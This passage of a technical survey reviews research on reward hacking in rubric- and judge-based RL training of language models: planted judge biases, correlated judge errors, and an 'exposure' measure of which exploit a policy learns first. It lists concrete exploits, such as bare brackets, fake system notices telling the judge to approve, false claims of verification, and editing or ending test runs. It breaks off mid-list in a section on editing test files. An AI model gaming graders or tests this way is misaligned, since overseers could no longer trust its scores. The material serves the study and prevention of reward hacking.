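Mahmoud and colleagues also categorized the 53,447 cases across the four main runs in which the training verifier credited a criterion that the whole panel rejected. GPT-5.4 used the verifier's and the panel's explanations to describe each failure in one sentence, and a smaller model assigned that sentence to a category. The verifier had accepted an answer that met only part of a compound criterion in 36.0% of cases, treated something unstated as stated in 34.6%, and accepted a related concept or a matching topic instead of the precise claim in 29.4%. The weak verifier made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but these shares were nearly the same for both verifiers and in both subjects, and barely changed during training.

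The three categories describe how the verifier went wrong but give little information about what in the answer caused the mistake. Their roughly equal shares therefore don't show that three separate flaws each earned about a third of the unearned reward. In the medical run with the weak verifier, answers became about four times as long. A longer answer contains more statements that nearly satisfy some criterion, so this one change could have produced more mistakes of all three types. That would also explain why the shares stayed so steady.

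Each case also gets a single label. If a verifier made two mistakes about a criterion and either would have been enough for credit, the label records only one of them. Attribution would require regrading the same answers with each type of mistake, and each combination of types, removed from the verifier. Without those grades, $v(S)$ is unknown for every set $S$ that contains some but not all failure types. One could instead infer the responsible flaws from triggers in logged outputs, but that approach has its own assumptions.

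### The self-internalization gap

Running three frontier judges at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a measure that needs only the policy's own probabilities. They show the policy the rubric and sample ten answers to each prompt. They then calculate the average log-probability per token that the same policy assigns to those answers without the rubric in view ($\ell^{\text{prompt}}$) and with it ($\ell^{\text{cond}}$). The self-internalization gap is the mean difference:

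$$\Delta = \text{mean}\bigl[\ell^{\text{prompt}} - \ell^{\text{cond}}\bigr].$$

The gap is normally negative because the policy was given the rubric when it wrote the answers. As the gap approaches zero, the policy's ordinary answers become more like those it would write with the rubric.

In all four runs, the gap closely followed the panel's reward, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. Under the weak verifiers, the training reward did not show when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues checked two more mundane explanations for the gap closing, worse rubric-guided answers and longer answers. The panel's scores for the rubric-guided answers held steady, at 0.75 to 0.83 in medicine and 0.65 to 0.69 in science, so those answers had not deteriorated until they resembled the ordinary ones. The gap stopped closing in the weak-verifier runs, where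 answers lengthened most, which counts against a mechanical effect of length.

A developer can use the measure to estimate roughly when training has stopped helping, but not to identify a flaw. Because its unit is log-probability, it also can't show how much of the reward is unearned. It misses gaps in the rubric because it compares the policy with answers written to satisfy that rubric. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the measure kept improving through the final checkpoint, even though judges without the rubric preferred the original model.

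### Planting one known bias

A reference panel can detect unearned reward without revealing which flaw produced it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this difficulty by choosing the flaw themselves. They built CHERRL, a training environment for planting known biases in a judge. They model an ordinary judge's score for an output $y$ as

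$$J(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + B(y) + \epsilon,$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the true quality, $\epsilon$ is noise, and $B$ is the joint effect of all the judge's biases, which may interact. Nobody can observe $r_{\text{true}}$ or $B$ directly. CHERRL therefore starts with a "clean" judge and adds a bonus:

$$J_{\text{biased}}(y) = J_{\text{clean}}(y) + \alpha\, b(y).$$

A second judge sets $b$ to 1 if the output has a chosen feature and to 0 otherwise. In the main experiments $\alpha$ was 0.5, which is large on a scale from 0 to 1. "Clean" means only that the score contains no planted bonus, so a clean score still reflects any flaws the judge already had.

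Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on two sets of tasks, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical advice. On each set, they planted four biases in separate runs: preferences for certain words, a warm tone, self-praise, and a fixed format.

They dated the onset of hacking with two signals, the average gap between the biased and clean scores and the share of high-scoring outputs that had the planted feature. They smoothed both over five steps and tried twelve pairs of thresholds. For each pair, they noted the first step at which both signals reached their thresholds, and they took the most common of the twelve steps as the onset. Since the gap is $\alpha$ times the share of outputs that received the bonus, errors by the clean judge cancel out. But this also means that the onset marks when the exploit becomes common, whether or not quality has begun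 to fall.

| Tasks | Planted bias | Onset (step) | Range over thresholds | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |
| VerInstruct | Tone | No hacking | – | – |
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
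| HealthBench | Format | No hacking | – | – |

In the six runs with hacking, the biased score kept climbing while the clean score levelled off or fell. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that the other two policies rarely produced the planted feature, because warm closing phrases are uncommon in instruction-following tasks and rigid formats are uncommon in medical advice. This would fit how GRPO works.

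The odds ratio in the table measures whether the feature tended to accompany good work early in training. Let $p_1$ be the share of successful outputs that had the feature and $p_0$ the share of unsuccessful ones, where success means a clean score above 0.5. Then

$$\text{OR} = \frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}.$$

Wang and colleagues calculated this ratio over the first 60 steps, before any hacking had begun. Within each set of tasks, hacking began later when the ratio was lower. Their explanation is that training reinforces both success and a feature that accompanies it, so the policy soon produces that feature often enough to find the bonus.

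Six runs provide little evidence for this relationship, and a further test weakens it. Wang and colleagues repeated two of the runs, words on HealthBench and format on VerInstruct, with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. At both bonus sizes, the word bias had the lower odds ratio, but its onset came more than 180 steps before that of the format bias. Wang and colleagues nevertheless describe the relationship as holding for every bonus size. Unlike exposure, the odds ratio also doesn't account for how common the feature is.

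Each CHERRL run had exactly one planted bias. This makes attribution easy, because the bonus is known for every output, but the experiments don't test how flaws interact. Wang and colleagues say that the design could be extended to several biases. If this were done by adding a second bonus, the two flaws would be additive in the score by construction. The experiment could then show whether learning one exploit helps or hinders learning another, but not how two biases combine in a judge's verdict.

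### Finding the onset from training logs

Wang and colleagues also used CHERRL to test an agent that searches training logs for when reward hacking began. The agent has access to the prompts, rubrics, outputs and overall scores from each step, but not the clean score or the planted bonus. It compares early outputs with late ones, guesses the exploit, measures how common it is at different steps, and narrows down the period in which it spread.

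The better of the agent's two versions came within 16 steps of the reference onset in five of the six runs with hacking. It was 82 steps late in the sixth, the format run on VerInstruct, where the exploit spread gradually. Two simpler monitors, which judged a fixed sample of steps one at a time, raised no alarm in three of the runs. Since every test run contained hacking, the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

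The agent was less reliable at naming the exploit than at dating its onset. In the HealthBench tone run, it dated the onset to within seven steps but described the exploit as padding with commentary about the answer. The other version dated the onset of self-praise on HealthBench to within one step but called the self-praise a format template. An investigator could use the agent to choose which checkpoints to examine, but should not take its label as a diagnosis.

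### When the reference shares the flaw

If a flaw adds the same amount to the training score and the reference score, subtracting one from the other cancels it, and the unearned reward is counted as real improvement. This is the main objection to using one language model to check another. CHERRL contains a possible example. The model trained with the self-praise bonus on VerInstruct scored 23.7 on IFBench, a test of verifiable instructions, against 33.3 for a model trained without a planted bias. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, the self-praising model scored higher, 10.5 against 8.5, so using Arena-Hard as the reference would have hidden the damage. Wang and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard's judge shares some of the preferences the policies learned to exploit.

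Judges from different companies share more errors than their separate origins suggest. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked three frontier models from different providers which of two responses was better. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but the correlation $\bar\rho$ between their errors was 0.56. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent judges:

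$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho} = \frac{3}{1 + 2 \times 0.56} \approx 1.4.$$

The three made the same error 7.7 times as often as expected by chance, so unanimity is weaker evidence than it looks. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models judged whether one sentence follows from another. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

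Neither experiment used rubrics, but *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) did. It compared language models with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities without written reasoning. On the criteria where Jev was most confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, against about 50% expected by chance. All these judges also tended to grade more harshly than people on six of seven sets of criteria with graded levels. A panel with this shared harshness would reject some credit that the policy deserved, which would distort the exploitation rate in the opposite direction from shared leniency.

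Flaws that graders share matter more during training, because a policy can search for them. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that combining several reward models reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, since all the models made similar errors. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy trained against several evaluators at once kept gaining reward while its true accuracy on maths problems declined. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that a doubt shared by judges led the trained model to refuse, and that using a jury of judges did not prevent this. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that policies could learn outputs that deceived even the stronger judge that evaluated them, which had also labelled the smaller judges' training examples.

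As safeguards, Mahmoud and colleagues use a panel drawn from three model families, although GPT-5.4 comes from OpenAI, which also made both training verifiers. They count a credit as exploitation only when the whole panel rejects it, and call the resulting rate a lower bound. They also compared the graders with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts per subject. On an agreement scale where 100 is perfect, the panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, about the same as human graders compared with one another.

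The strong training verifier, however, scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, so it was about as close to the experts as the panel was. Its exploitation rate of 15% to 28% could therefore be mostly disagreement between equally good graders. The rise under the weak verifier is harder to explain this way, because that verifier was further from the experts (76.3 and 74.5) and the medical policy's HealthBench score also fell late in training. But the experts had graded answers from older models that had not trained against these verifiers. The paper also acknowledges that the panel and the verifiers may share flaws.

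Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, best answer the objection by looking at how the two scores move rather than at the size of the gap. A fixed bias in a judge shifts its whole curve by a constant, so it can't make the reference score fall while the training score rises. They trained another policy on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reference. Both scores rose until about step 240, when the reference score peaked at 31%. It then declined while the training score climbed to 72%. In science, the reference score fell 22 points from its peak. These results usefully replicate the earlier one, but they aren't fully independent of it because the two papers share one author, a source of rubrics and the weak verifier.

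A bias can also change as the policy's outputs change, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't exclude this. If the reference judge penalised length too heavily, its score would fall as answers grew longer, even if they were no worse. This is unlikely to explain the whole decline, because late in training the answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the length limit. A fall in the reference score while the training score rises is good evidence of hacking, but the test would miss a flaw that both judges share, because exploiting it raises both scores.

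If only the direction of the curves is trustworthy, an investigator knows that some reward is unearned but not how much there is to divide among the flaws. Estimating the amount requires a reference whose errors differ from the grader's. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of frontier models and small open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.07, compared with 0.42 between frontier models from different providers. A mixed panel therefore contains more independent information, but it was slightly less accurate than the three frontier judges alone (91.5% against 93.3%).

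*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) recommends measuring a judge's error separately for each model it grades, using known correct answers. For a trained policy, this means having experts check a sample of outputs from late in training, when exploits are common. The investigator can then estimate how wrong the reference is on these outputs and correct the total before dividing it.

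## Which flaw a policy learns first, and what replaces it

A policy trained against a flawed grader usually exploits only one or two of the grader's flaws, and some policies barely exploit any. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, Qwen models trained on about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit learned to hack very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks.

### Exposure

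Since GRPO can reinforce only what the policy produces, how much a flaw pays depends on two rates. The policy's propensity, $p$, is how often it produces the trigger. The grader's false-positive rate, $f$, is how often it accepts a wrong output with that trigger. Lyu, Zhao and Qin, in *Which Loopholes Get Found*, call the product of the two the flaw's exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = p \times f.$$

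Multiplying it by the number of outputs in a training step gives the number of times per step that the flaw pays. Here is an invented judge with three flaws, scoring 256 outputs per step:

| Trigger | Propensity | False-positive rate | Exposure | Paid outputs per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank answer | 0.1% | 90% | 0.09% | 0.23 |
| Claim to have checked the work | 2% | 40% | 0.80% | 2.05 |
| Restated question | 5% | 5% | 0.25% | 0.64 |

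Claiming to have checked the work is rewarded nine times as often as leaving the answer blank, although it has neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest propensity. An audit of the judge alone would rank the blank answer as the worst flaw, but the policy hardly ever leaves an answer blank. If a habit took about 300 rewarded outputs to form and these rates stayed constant, the policy would learn to claim it had checked the work in about 150 steps, to restate the question in about 470 and to leave the answer blank in about 1,300.

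A policy's propensity to exploit a flaw can change for reasons unrelated to the flaw. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes a planted flaw that made the grader accept wrong outputs whose length fell within a certain interval. Policies exploited it most when the interval was near the average length they reached under an accurate grader, probably because ordinary learning had brought their outputs to that length.

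### Why hard prompts favour exploits

Exposure counts rewards, but a reward's effect on the policy depends on the rest of its group. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the standard deviation, and the result is called the advantage. Suppose a judge passes or fails each of eight outputs and accepts a share $q$ of them. The average score is $q$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}$, so an accepted output has the advantage

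$$A = \frac{1-q}{\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}} = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

On hard prompts, where the judge accepts about 20% of outputs, this is $\sqrt{5.6/1.6} \approx 1.87$. On easy prompts, where it accepts about 64%, it is $\sqrt{2.52/5.12} \approx 0.70$. An accepted exploit therefore gets about 2.7 times as strong a push on the hard prompts. (A real group of eight can only have an acceptance share in eighths, so these are values for average conditions. An exploit that earns the only reward in its group gets 2.47.)

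The judge also rejects some attempts at the exploit, and these get a negative advantage. Averaged over accepted and rejected attempts, the advantage of a trigger with false-positive rate $f$ is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{7}{8}}\;\frac{f-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}.$$

The average is positive only if the judge accepts the trigger more often than it accepts the policy's other outputs. With $f = 0.5$, it is about $+0.70$ on the hard prompts and $-0.27$ on the easy ones. Training would therefore discourage this exploit on easy prompts, even though the judge accepts it half the time.

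This would explain a result from the controlled arithmetic tasks in *Checking the Checkers*. A planted flaw that rewarded the word "python" cut the policy's accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%, but the policy did not exploit a flaw that worked only half the time. Across these tasks, the damage tracked the trigger's initial frequency multiplied by the advantage it gave.

### Fourteen patterns and seven judges

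Lyu, Zhao and Qin tested whether exposure, measured before training, predicts which flaw a policy exploits first. They trained a policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on maths problems with integer answers. Seven language models with 0.5 to 35 billion parameters served as judges. The flaws occurred naturally in the judges, each of which sometimes accepted worthless answers of 14 known kinds, such as a lone "{", random characters, or the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them. The 35-billion-parameter judge, released in 2026, accepted the lone "{" on 84.7% of problems and almost nothing else.

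The untrained policy produced these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses, too rarely for a short run to reinforce them. Lyu and colleagues therefore first raised the policy's propensity for each pattern by fine-tuning it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some of them replaced by the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, depending on the dose. Using a Latin square, they split the patterns at random into three groups and rotated the doses across three starting policies, so that every pattern had every dose once. A pattern's propensity was then not systematically related to how readily the judges accepted it.

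The experiment consisted of 36 GRPO runs of 300 steps each, with the judge as the only source of reward. Four judges accounted for 24 runs, half on hard problems and half on easy ones. Another nine runs used the three remaining judges on hard problems, and the other three started from a policy without planted patterns. A pattern counted as exploited once the rate of wrong answers that showed it and were accepted by the judge had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

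In all 12 runs where the policy exploited a pattern, the first one it exploited had the highest exposure. That pattern also had the highest false-positive rate in 6 of the runs and the highest propensity in 2, but in 5 it had neither. The policy never exploited a pattern with fewer than 1.92 expected rewarded outputs per step, and the time to the first exploit was roughly inversely proportional to exposure.

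The false-positive rate alone still predicts fairly well which patterns a policy exploits. In the 24 runs with the main four judges, a randomly chosen exploited pattern had a higher exposure than a randomly chosen unexploited one 97.4% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the false-positive rate and 84.7% for propensity. An audit of the grader alone can therefore give a reasonable shortlist, but it is much less reliable for predicting which flaw the policy will learn first. The 12 successes also amount to fewer than 12 independent tests, because those runs began from only three policies.

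All 12 runs were on hard problems. In 7 of the 12 pairs of runs that differed only in difficulty, the policy exploited a pattern on the hard problems and none on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened. Several patterns on the easy problems had exposures well above 1.92, up to 9.4, but were never common enough in the policy's outputs to count as exploited. Adjusting exposure for the average advantage raised the 97.4% figure to 99.3%, mostly by ranking these patterns lower. GRPO's division by the standard deviation explains only part of the effect, because without it an accepted exploit would still have about twice the advantage on hard problems as on easy ones. The two sets of problems also came from partly different sources, and nobody trained on hard and easy problems from a single source.

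Exposure also helps explain why policies can exploit a more accurate judge more often. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reported that a policy began exploiting a fine-tuned judge after about 450 training iterations, mostly with single symbols and gibberish, even though the judge had done well on static tests. The less accurate model it was fine-tuned from was not exploited in the same way. In the new runs on hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original model in one. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on ordinary answers (0.979 against 0.933), but it accepted the lone "{" on 63% of problems, against 13% for the original.

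### Two patterns at a time

In the main runs, planted patterns replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, which is far from normal training. Lyu and colleagues therefore ran six more tests with only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that exposure pointed to one pattern and either the false-positive rate or propensity pointed to the other. They recorded their predictions before training.

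The patterns were a single bracket ("{"), the opening phrase "Thought process:", a claim that advanced algorithms had confirmed the answer, a fake proof that announces theorems without stating them, and a fake system notice instructing the judge to approve. In the table, each pair of figures follows the order of the patterns.

| Run | Planted patterns | Propensity | False-positive rate | Paid outputs per step | First exploited (step) | Later exploited (step) |
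|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Boast, sham proof | 2.13%, 0.59% | 61%, 90% | 3.33, 1.35 | Boast (60) | None |
| 2 | Boast, sham proof | 2.16%, 0.39% | 61%, 90% | 3.37, 0.89 | Boast (50) | Sham proof (70) |
| 3 | Bracket, opener | 2.46%, 0.66% | 69%, 86% | 4.33, 1.46 | Bracket (40) | Opener (50) |
| 4 | Bracket, opener | 2.58%, 0.56% | 69%, 86% | 4.55, 1.24 | Bracket (40) | Opener (170) |
| 5 | Sham proof, fake notice | 1.40%, 1.87% | 90%, 30% | 3.23, 1.43 | Sham proof (60) | None |
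| 6 | Sham proof, fake notice | 1.59%, 2.02% | 90%, 30% | 3.66, 1.55 | Sham proof (50) | None |

Exposure correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in all six runs. The false-positive rate alone predicted the wrong pattern in the first four runs, and propensity alone did so in the last two. These runs are a stronger test than the main runs because each began from its own starting policy. The timing predictions were less exact. Every first exploit appeared within its predicted window, but all six came early, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step.

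### Rare triggers and easy tasks

These experiments show which flaw a policy learns first when propensities are high enough for it to learn one within 300 steps. They do not show how often ordinary training reaches that point, and the three runs without planted patterns had no exploitation. The policy was small, and the 14 competing patterns were all ones that the detectors already recognised. A larger policy might exploit a pattern outside this list, for which nobody has measured a propensity or a false-positive rate.

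Sampling before training can also miss rare patterns. A pattern that never appears in 4,000 samples could still earn reward up to 0.19 times per step, which may not matter in a short run but might in a long one. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) gives some evidence that rare patterns can matter in longer runs. The company trained a one-billion-parameter model to write stories about an ancient forest, with a hidden reward for including a particular word. Using the word always earned the reward, so only the model's propensity to use it varied. "Midnight" was in 1.56% of the stories at the start and reached half of them after 18 steps. "Copper" started at 0.31% and took 45 steps. "Tuesday" started at 0.16% and was in 47.7% of the stories after 100 steps, still rising.

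The rarer words generally took longer, as expected from lower exposure, but not in proportion. "Midnight" was five times as common as "copper" but only two and a half times as fast. Some of this mismatch may be measurement error, since the lowest frequencies are multiples of about one in 640 and so are probably based on only a few stories. Either way, a formula for the onset step that fits one training setup may not fit another.

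Prime Intellect's results on difficulty differ from those of Lyu and colleagues. In a second set of tasks, the model had to follow writing instructions, and the hidden reward was for the word "silver". The word spread fastest, in 38 steps, when the instructions were nearly impossible to satisfy. But it also spread quickly, in 47 and 51 steps, when the instructions were so easy that the model satisfied them from the start. It spread most slowly, in 58 and 77 steps, when the model could still improve at the task.

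The way the rewards combined probably explains the disagreement about easy tasks. Prime Intellect added the hidden reward to the task reward, so once every output earned full marks on the task, only "silver" could make one output score higher than another. The judges in the other experiment could only pass or fail an answer, so an exploit could score no higher than a correct answer. Easy prompts should therefore protect against a flaw whose reward replaces the reward for doing the task, but not against one whose reward is added to it.

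### Why the winner takes nearly all

Lyu and colleagues saw only one or two exploits in each run, although the judges accepted many more patterns. Part of the explanation is that frequent outputs gain more from training than rare ones with the same reward. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, analyse two outputs that a grader rewards equally, with probabilities $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$. In their simplified model, one GRPO update changes the logarithm of the ratio between them by an expected

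$$\eta A^{+} K (\pi_1 - \pi_2),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $A^{+}$ is the advantage of a rewarded output and $K$ is the number of outputs in the group. If $\pi_1$ is larger, the change is positive. The gap then widens, which makes the next change larger. Once an output's probability is far below $1/K$, most groups contain no example of it, so it gets no reinforcement and loses probability as the others gain.

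Lochab and colleagues studied why models lose variety in their correct solutions, but their argument uses only the reward, so it applies equally to two exploits with the same false-positive rate. However, the threshold of $1/K$ is for a single prompt, which makes it too strict for exploits like the lone bracket. A bracket works on every prompt, so a reward for it anywhere in a batch of 256 outputs can reinforce it. This is how patterns with a propensity of about 2% could take over in groups of eight.

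Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, reach a similar conclusion for GRPO and two related algorithms, DAPO and GSPO. They define a strategy as a set of outputs that training tends to strengthen or weaken together, and prove that, under their assumptions about learning rates and output lengths, nearly all of the probability eventually goes to a single strategy. They also prove that a common safeguard, a penalty for moving away from the original model, cannot prevent this if the best strategy's lead in reward is large enough relative to the penalty. They tested ways of solving problems, so extending the result to exploits is again an inference.

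The winning exploit also removes the score differences needed to reinforce other exploits. If all eight responses in a group use it and the judge accepts them all, every score equals the average and GRPO gets no learning signal from that group. Another exploit can become more common only where the judge rejects some of the responses that use the winning one.

### Takeovers

The judge often rejects some of those copies, which allows other exploits to become more common. In runs 2, 3 and 4 of the table, the second pattern had replaced the first by step 300, even though its starting exposure was only 0.89 to 1.46. Across all the experiments, six runs had a later exploit, and in all six the judge accepted it more often than the one it followed.

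At the start of run 3, the judge accepted about 21% of the policy's outputs, so both the bracket ($f = 0.69$) and the opener ($f = 0.86$) had a positive average advantage. The bracket grew first because the policy produced it almost four times as often. As brackets filled the groups, the overall acceptance rate $q$ rose towards 0.69, so the bracket's average advantage fell towards zero while the opener's was still about 0.34. The opener began to replace the bracket after only ten more steps.

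Exposure at the start therefore predicts which flaw the policy exploits first. After that, the false-positive rate becomes more important, provided the policy still produces the rival flaw's trigger. In run 1, the judge accepted the sham proof more often than the boast, but the policy had stopped producing sham proofs by the time they would have had the advantage, so it kept using the boast.

A single checkpoint tends to show one flaw even when the policy has exploited several. In run 3, an investigator would find the bracket exploit at step 40 and the opener at step 300, and one who looked only at step 300 might conclude that the bracket had never mattered. It helps to store outputs from many checkpoints and count even the rare triggers, because an exploit can take over only if the policy still produces its trigger.

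### What replaces a closed flaw

Lyu and colleagues repeated four of their runs, each with one pattern closed by a rule that rejected it automatically. In two runs they closed the pattern with the judge's highest false-positive rate, which had not been the winner, and the same winner emerged as before. In the other two they closed the winner itself. A different pattern took over, and the first exploit came only 10 and 20 steps later than in the original runs.

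Exposure predicted three of the four winners, and the false-positive rate predicted none. In the run where exposure failed, it ranked the fake notice first. The judge accepted the notice 30% of the time, but it also accepted 26% of the policy's ordinary outputs, so the notice had almost no average advantage and never spread. The actual winner ranked third by exposure and only second after adjusting for average advantage, so neither exposure nor the adjusted score is dependable when the leading candidates are close.

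All four runs started again from the same kind of checkpoint as the originals. Developers who discover an exploit during training may instead close it and continue with a policy whose propensities have already changed. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, tried this with a 14-billion-parameter coding model. The test harness had three flaws: a program could return an object that compares equal to anything, end the test run early, or alter the test configuration. After about 180 steps, when 40% of outputs were hacks, they copied the model and continued training with two of the flaws closed.

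Sixty steps later, the exploit that was still open made up 85% to 91% of all hacks, whichever of the three it was. Closing two flaws did not reduce the hacking, since the remaining exploit alone appeared in 49% to 61% of outputs. Because only one known flaw was left open, the experiment could not test a prediction about which exploit the policy would switch to, but it does show that a policy can switch to any of the three quickly.

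In another branch, Beigi and colleagues replaced the flawed harness with a complete set of tests for 80 steps, and the share of hacks fell to 3%. When they restored the flawed harness, hacking returned to 25% of outputs in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps when training began from scratch. Closing a flaw removes the credit for exploiting it, and a penalty for detected hacks, such as the one in *Countdown-Code* (2026), reduces that credit, but neither necessarily returns the policy to its original state. Continued training from a late checkpoint therefore shows what this policy would do next, rather than what it would have learned without the flaw, which retraining from the start shows.

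After a patch, the policy may also return to the old exploit in a less obvious form, as happened with the patched regulations in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. When that experiment ran for 100 rounds of patching instead of 10, scores peaked early in most environments, but new loopholes kept accumulating until the end.

### Predicting when hacking takes over

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tried to predict when hacking would take over a run, but not which flaw would be responsible. For each training prompt, their simulator tracks the probabilities that the policy solves it, hacks, or does something else. At each simulated step, it draws outputs from these probabilities, then updates the probabilities using rules learned from a few real runs. Under these rules, a successful hack on one prompt can make hacking more likely on others.

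They collected 325 training runs on coding problems. In the main test, they fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict the onset of hacking in a 4-billion-parameter model under eight training recipes, which varied the learning rate, the order of the prompts and the number of outputs per prompt. They defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the outputs were hacks. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, and the predicted and actual rankings of the recipes had a correlation of 0.85. Estimates from five real runs of each recipe did worse, with an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67. Both methods had an error of exactly zero on one recipe, probably because its runs never reached the threshold and so were assigned the final step as their onset. Without that recipe, the simulator's average error is 12.9%.

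Deng and colleagues found that the initial rate of hacking did not determine the onset, and some policies that hacked more at first took longer to reach 50%. This is compatible with the exposure results, which rank the flaws open to a single policy and do not compare policies or recipes. Sampling more outputs per prompt made the onset earlier, presumably because rare hacks turned up sooner. Starting with easy prompts also made it earlier, possibly because the hard prompts were then grouped late in training, when few correct answers competed with the hacks.

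One of their environments tests the limits of exposure as a predictor. The grader accepted any program that passed the examples printed in the problem. At first, many of the programs that passed only those examples were honest but incorrect attempts, and far fewer had hard-coded answers. Yet hard-coding eventually dominated, even though incorrect attempts had the higher exposure if they count as one pattern. Deng and colleagues don't explain the reversal, but hard-coding passes the examples almost every time, whereas an incorrect program passes by luck. Incorrect programs also have little in common that training could reinforce. Exposure is most useful when each pattern is a single behaviour that the policy can learn to repeat.

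### When a strong bias barely reaches the policy

A large bias in a grader can also have a small effect because training passes little of it to the policy. Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026), in *Behavioral Canaries*, measured this while developing a way to detect whether a company trains its models on customers' documents. They put a marker in some documents and gave better feedback to answers that responded to the marker with an odd string, such as a row of emojis or a made-up signature. These examples made up 1% of the training data. They then trained a reward model on the feedback and used it to train a policy.

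The reward model learned the preference well. On two sets of tasks, the marker raised the reward model's score for answers containing the string by 0.48 and 0.53. In the trained policy, the marker raised the log-probability of the string by only about 0.08 and 0.12, making the string roughly 8% and 13% more likely. Chen and colleagues say the policy received 17% to 23% of the reward model's bias. These percentages are only a rough guide, because they come from dividing a change in log-probability by a change in reward score.

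They attribute the loss to the penalty for moving away from the original model, which their training used and the runs by Lyu and colleagues did not. Propensity also mattered here. If the string was too rare, the policy never produced it and could not discover the reward, so they added an explicit instruction to the prompts to make it appear. When only 0.1% of the data was marked, the marked examples had almost no effect on the policy.

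## How one exploit hides another

A flaw can look harmless because another flaw or exploit hides it. When two flaws are redundant, one still raises the score after the other is fixed. During training, a policy that already earns high reward from one exploit may gain nothing from a different one. The exploit that survives may also be the one the detector doesn't cover. Exploits can also hide what the policy can do, because a task it passed by cheating gives no evidence of whether it could have passed honestly.

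### Masking in the score

In the invented essay grader, closing either K or C changed nothing because the other flaw earned the same credit. A real example is the task that asked for a virtual display that reports three screen resolutions. Agents passed it with fake packages, fake processes and fake binaries, each of which was enough alone. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* that patching any one of these routes leaves the others open.

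Auditors face the same problem, because a search tends to stop at the first route that works. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* compared a single repair, based on up to 15 successful attacks, with a loop that repaired the grader after a successful attack and then searched again. The loop left fewer routes open. On a task involving the Astropy software library, the attacker first replaced the grader's tests, then disabled the function that compared the results, then overwrote the function that the repair had put in its place. A stronger model later succeeded in all three attempts against the grader that had been repaired once, and in none against the grader produced by the loop.

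A score that falls only when the investigator closes both flaws is the sign of redundancy. Outputs that contain two known triggers are a good place to look for redundancy.

Redundancy that comes only from a pass mark is easier to detect, because closing one flaw still lowers the underlying score. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) describes the same effect in image classifiers, which often rely on shortcuts such as the background. Two shortcuts can together override the object itself, even though changing either one alone doesn't change the answer. Recording the classifier's underlying score would reveal both shortcuts, which a test that checks only for changed answers would miss. Recording the score wouldn't help with K and C, because they are redundant in the underlying score too.

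### Masking during training

Under GRPO, once one exploit fills a group of samples, training does little to reinforce the others. In the main experiments of *Which Loopholes Get Found*, ten patterns on hard problems had enough exposure to take off but never did, and nine of them lost to a pattern with higher exposure in the same run.

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this more clearly in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. They trained Qwen3-8B on the arithmetic task from *Countdown-Code*, in which the policy must combine given whole numbers to reach a target, using ordinary arithmetic and each number exactly once. The policy works on two Python files. The solution file has a blank for the expression, and the test file checks which numbers the expression uses and what it equals. The policy returns both files and gets the full reward if its solution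 passes the version of the test it returned.

The policy can therefore cheat by editing the test or the problem. One problem gives it the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10 and the target 57. It has three main ways to cheat:

- **Trivial test:** replace the test with one that always passes.
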